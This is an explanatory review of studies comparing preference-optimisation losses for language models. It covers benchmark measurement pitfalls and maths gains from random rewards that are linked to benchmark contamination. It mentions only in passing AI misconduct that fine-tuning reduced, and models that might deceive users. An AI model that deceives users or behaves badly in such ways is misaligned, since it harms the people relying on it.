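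ORPO and ASFT had to be changed before the comparison because both originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation in a single stage, and neither had a *β*. In a preliminary experiment, giving ORPO a separate fine-tuning stage raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. A comparison of the original recipes would have put DPO almost 9 points ahead, and readers might have attributed the gap to DPO's loss function, although nearly all of it came from the extra stage. In the main experiment, tuning the new *β* added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

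The team tried at least six values of *β* for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates. It also repeated the comparison on maths, using Qwen2.5 models and six benchmarks with checkable answers:

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, mean of three best settings | Maths average, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 26.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 27.1% | 32.3% |
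| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3% | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.8% | 31.0% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 30.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 30.8% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 20.3% | 30.8% |

In Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, no loss clearly beat DPO. ORPO's best setting led by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but the standard error of that gap is about 1 point, and ORPO fell behind when the researchers averaged the three best settings. They chose the best settings by their scores on the same benchmark, so those scores are probably a little too high. Without length control, ORPO's lead over DPO was larger, at 28.6% to 23.7%, a gap of nearly three standard errors, but ORPO may simply have written longer answers.

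The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses is more convincing. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. If the type of loss made no difference, a split this clean in this direction would have a 1 in 70 chance of occurring on any one benchmark. Extra tuning can't explain the pairwise losses' advantage, since they had between 7 and 24 settings each, while the pointwise losses had between 24 and 36. Judge bias is also unlikely to explain it, because the same split appeared on the maths tests with the 14-billion-parameter model.

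Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to move both answers' scores up or down together, which doesn't help rank them. In their simulations, this mattered only when the task was moderately hard for the model. Their experimental results were broadly consistent with this. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, all eight losses scored between 10.3% and 11.4% on AlpacaEval 2. On the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, the losses had win rates between 87% and 93%, and a pointwise loss had the highest.

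The paper also concludes that the formula for scoring an answer matters less than the type of loss. This is true of the losses in the table but not in general. When the team used the scoring formula from f-DPO, a variant it expected to do badly, the pairwise version averaged only 28.4% on the 14B maths tests, below every pointwise loss in the table. Switching that loss from pairwise to pointwise lowered the average by less than one further point.

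### Twenty losses and four model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models trained on problems from GSM8K's training set, and GSM8K was also the main test.

In the largest experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each. DPO averaged 49.8%, ORPO did best with 53.9%, and SimPO did worst with 38.2%. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO.

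The other variants could still be better than DPO. Li made 19 comparisons and so required a p-value below 0.0026 for each. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, a variant would have to beat DPO by about 5 points to meet that threshold. The paper also reports that 12 of the 20 loss functions each ended training with the same loss value on all five seeds. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracies it reports for those 12, which all vary between seeds.

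Li didn't tune the settings for each variant, and SimPO's look unfavourable. SimPO trains the preferred answer to lead the rejected one in average log probability per token, and *γ*/*β* sets the target lead. Gorbatovski and colleagues cite 0.5 as the recommended value, at which the preferred answer's tokens are typically about 1.6 times as likely as the rejected answer's. Li set *β* to 0.1 and *γ* to 0.5, which gives a ratio of 5, or about 148 times as likely. That target is so far out of reach that training keeps pushing the two answers apart almost regardless of how far apart they already are. SimPO's poor result may therefore be due more to these settings than to the method.

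SimPO's rank also changed with model size. Of five methods that Li tested at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, it came last at the smaller size and first at the larger:

| GSM8K accuracy | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

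The 3B starting model scored far below the 1.5B one because it rarely wrote its answers in the expected format. These scores use strict extraction, which counts only answers in that format. With flexible extraction, which looks for a number in any format, the same 3B model scored 62.9%, so it could solve most of the problems.

Changing the extraction rule also changes the apparent effect of training. These results come from single runs:

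| Model | Strict extraction | Flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|
| 3B starting model | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B after supervised fine-tuning | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| 3B after DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| 7B after DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B after SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

DPO seems to improve the 3B model by 6 points with strict extraction but worsen it by 20 points with flexible extraction. At 7B, switching from strict to flexible extraction moves SimPO from first place to fourth of five. Flexible extraction also has biases. SimPO's score is lower with it, perhaps because the software sometimes picks up a number that the model wrote after its answer.

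Li also found that a fault in the training software made runs with different seeds process the data in the same order, so supposedly separate runs were identical. He fixed the fault and repeated the main runs at 1.5B and 3B, but the 7B results still amount to one run per method. SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B could easily be luck, especially as two corrected DPO runs at 3B differed by 4 points.

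The 7B models also used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, while the main runs at smaller sizes updated every weight. Li found little difference between the two methods at 3B and attributes the reversal to model size. But the 3B scores mostly reflect formatting failures, so they are weak evidence about LoRA's effect at 7B.

The results on other benchmarks are better evidence of what the models learned. Among five methods at 1.5B parameters, GSM8K scores spanned 19.3 points, from 38.7% for SimPO to 58.0% for SGRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. On MATH, the same models scored within 0.54 points of each other. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods on MATH means little. The paper gives no MATH score for the starting model, so we can't tell whether all the methods improved it by about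 the same amount or none improved it.

Li gives starting scores for three general benchmarks covering science questions and common sense. At 1.5B parameters, training raised GSM8K accuracy by 7 to 27 points but changed the average on these three benchmarks by no more than 0.3 points. The methods therefore differed mostly in how well they prepared a model for one kind of test.

### Maths gains from random rewards

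GSM8K and MATH are also common tests for reinforcement learning, where gains can be even harder to interpret. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. When they rewarded correct answers, accuracy on MATH500 rose 29.1 points from 49.4%. When they assigned each reward by a virtual coin toss, it still rose 21.4 points.

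Random rewards work as a placebo here. If the effects of random-reward training and correctness information add, the correctness information contributed only about 8 of the 29 points. Without a random-reward arm, a 20-point gain from a new reward on this model and benchmark is little evidence that the reward itself helped. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards generally did not help Llama and OLMo 2 models, and they advise testing new rewards on several model families.

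Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced the gain to leaked questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Qwen completed none of the LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, which are newer than the model.

The AIME maths competition allows a rough comparison between older and newer problems. Qwen could complete 20% of the problems from AIME 2024 but none from AIME 2025. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, the rewards that didn't use true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. These figures are noisy because each competition has only 30 problems, but they fit the explanation that the 2024 problems leaked into Qwen's training data.

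Wu and colleagues also built a fresh test, RandomCalculation, from randomly generated arithmetic expressions. Rewards for accurate answers steadily improved the model, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. However, the team changed the training as well as the test, using arithmetic problems and giving partial credit for near misses because exact answers were too rare. Training the model on the original problems and testing it on new ones of the same kind would have been a cleaner check.

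Contamination alone doesn't explain how random rewards could lead a model to the right answers. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far each GRPO update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 50% reaches it at 60%, but a token at 85% never does, because 1.2 × 85% is more than 100%. Even random updates may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write.

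Shao and colleagues think Qwen improved after training on spurious rewards because the training reinforced its habit of reasoning in Python code, without running the code. Answers that used code this way were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for other answers, and the training raised their share from 65% to over 90%. Wu and colleagues think the training mainly drew out solutions Qwen had already memorised.

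Some of the gain also came from the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much better without the chat template used in the original test, and that much of the apparent improvement only raised the model to this higher score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several reinforcement learning papers. They argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat its starting checkpoint when the prompt includes worked examples.

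In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both the contamination and the clipping explanations for gains from random rewards. They calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to be a useful training signal. They also saw gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, so they argue that contamination can't be the whole cause. But they tested mainly on MATH500, and QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen, so it may have had similar exposure to the benchmark.

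*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against leakage as the sole explanation, because it used newly generated problems. The researchers trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on identical saved answers with identical random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding task-focused data. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average with one set of answers and 13.7 with another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9.

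The best runs gained much more than these averages. In the group that gained 4.5 points on average, one of the 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%. A team that trained many copies and reported only the best could have announced a 66-point gain from coin tosses.

Testing on new problems rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have practised the same kind of task. In another of Mao and colleagues' experiments, the training prompts contained a maths instruction followed by meaningless tokens, and accuracy in the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never passed 23%. Since the prompts contained no problem to solve, the training may have strengthened a way of answering that the model had already learned. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings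 and models.

### Data against loss function

Gorbatovski and colleagues' study also makes it possible to compare the effects of data and loss directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven different amounts of UltraChat data, from 1% to 100%, then applied all eight losses to each version and to the original base model. Increasing the share from 3% to 5% more than doubled the final AlpacaEval 2 score in some cases, a far larger effect than switching between pairwise losses. Beyond about 10%, or 21,000 conversations, more data added little, and the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses mattered more. The team had tuned its settings on the full dataset, which may have disadvantaged the models trained on less data.

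Data quality can matter even when the amount of data is similar. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude on advice data, misconduct nearly disappeared, but it barely fell when they skipped the final rewriting of the responses. Neither controlled study found as large a relative gap between well-tuned pairwise losses.

This comparison depends on which alternatives a team tries, because a sufficiently bad loss can do as much damage as bad data. In Li's study, a reinforcement learning variant called CISPO reduced the 1.5B model's GSM8K accuracy from 31.2% to 5.2%. Li estimates that the choice of loss is usually worth about one point, but his results for DPO and IPO at that size differ by three. A developer who already uses a standard pairwise loss will probably gain more from improving the data, but still needs to tune the loss's settings.

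### Small models and frontier recipes

Experiments on small open models, with one or two datasets, may be a poor guide to how the leading companies should train theirs. Gorbatovski and colleagues found almost no difference between pairwise and pointwise losses on AlpacaEval 2 with a 3-billion-parameter model, but a clear difference with an 8-billion-parameter model. Their explanation implies that the difference could disappear again in a model capable enough to do the task easily, so we can't assume that it grows with size or even exists in much larger models.

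Frontier recipes also contain stages that these studies mostly left out. Gorbatovski and colleagues deliberately used only fixed preference pairs, with no new answers generated during training. Li tested reinforcement learning only on the two smallest models. At 1.5B parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points but used over eight times as much processor time, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation.

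The objection that results from small models may not hold for larger ones is weaker when the claim under test also comes from small models. Many papers that propose a new loss support it with results from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. If the advantage disappears when another team tunes DPO properly on a similar model and the same data, the original evidence was weak, whatever happens at larger sizes. Measurement faults, such as an extraction rule that misreads correct answers, can also distort comparisons between large models.

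A more serious limitation for alignment is that neither study tested whether the models deceived users, admitted uncertainty or refused dangerous requests. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested chat quality, summarisation and maths, and Li tested maths, science questions and common sense. Two losses could produce models with equally good chat and maths scores that still differ in honesty or in how they handle dangerous requests.
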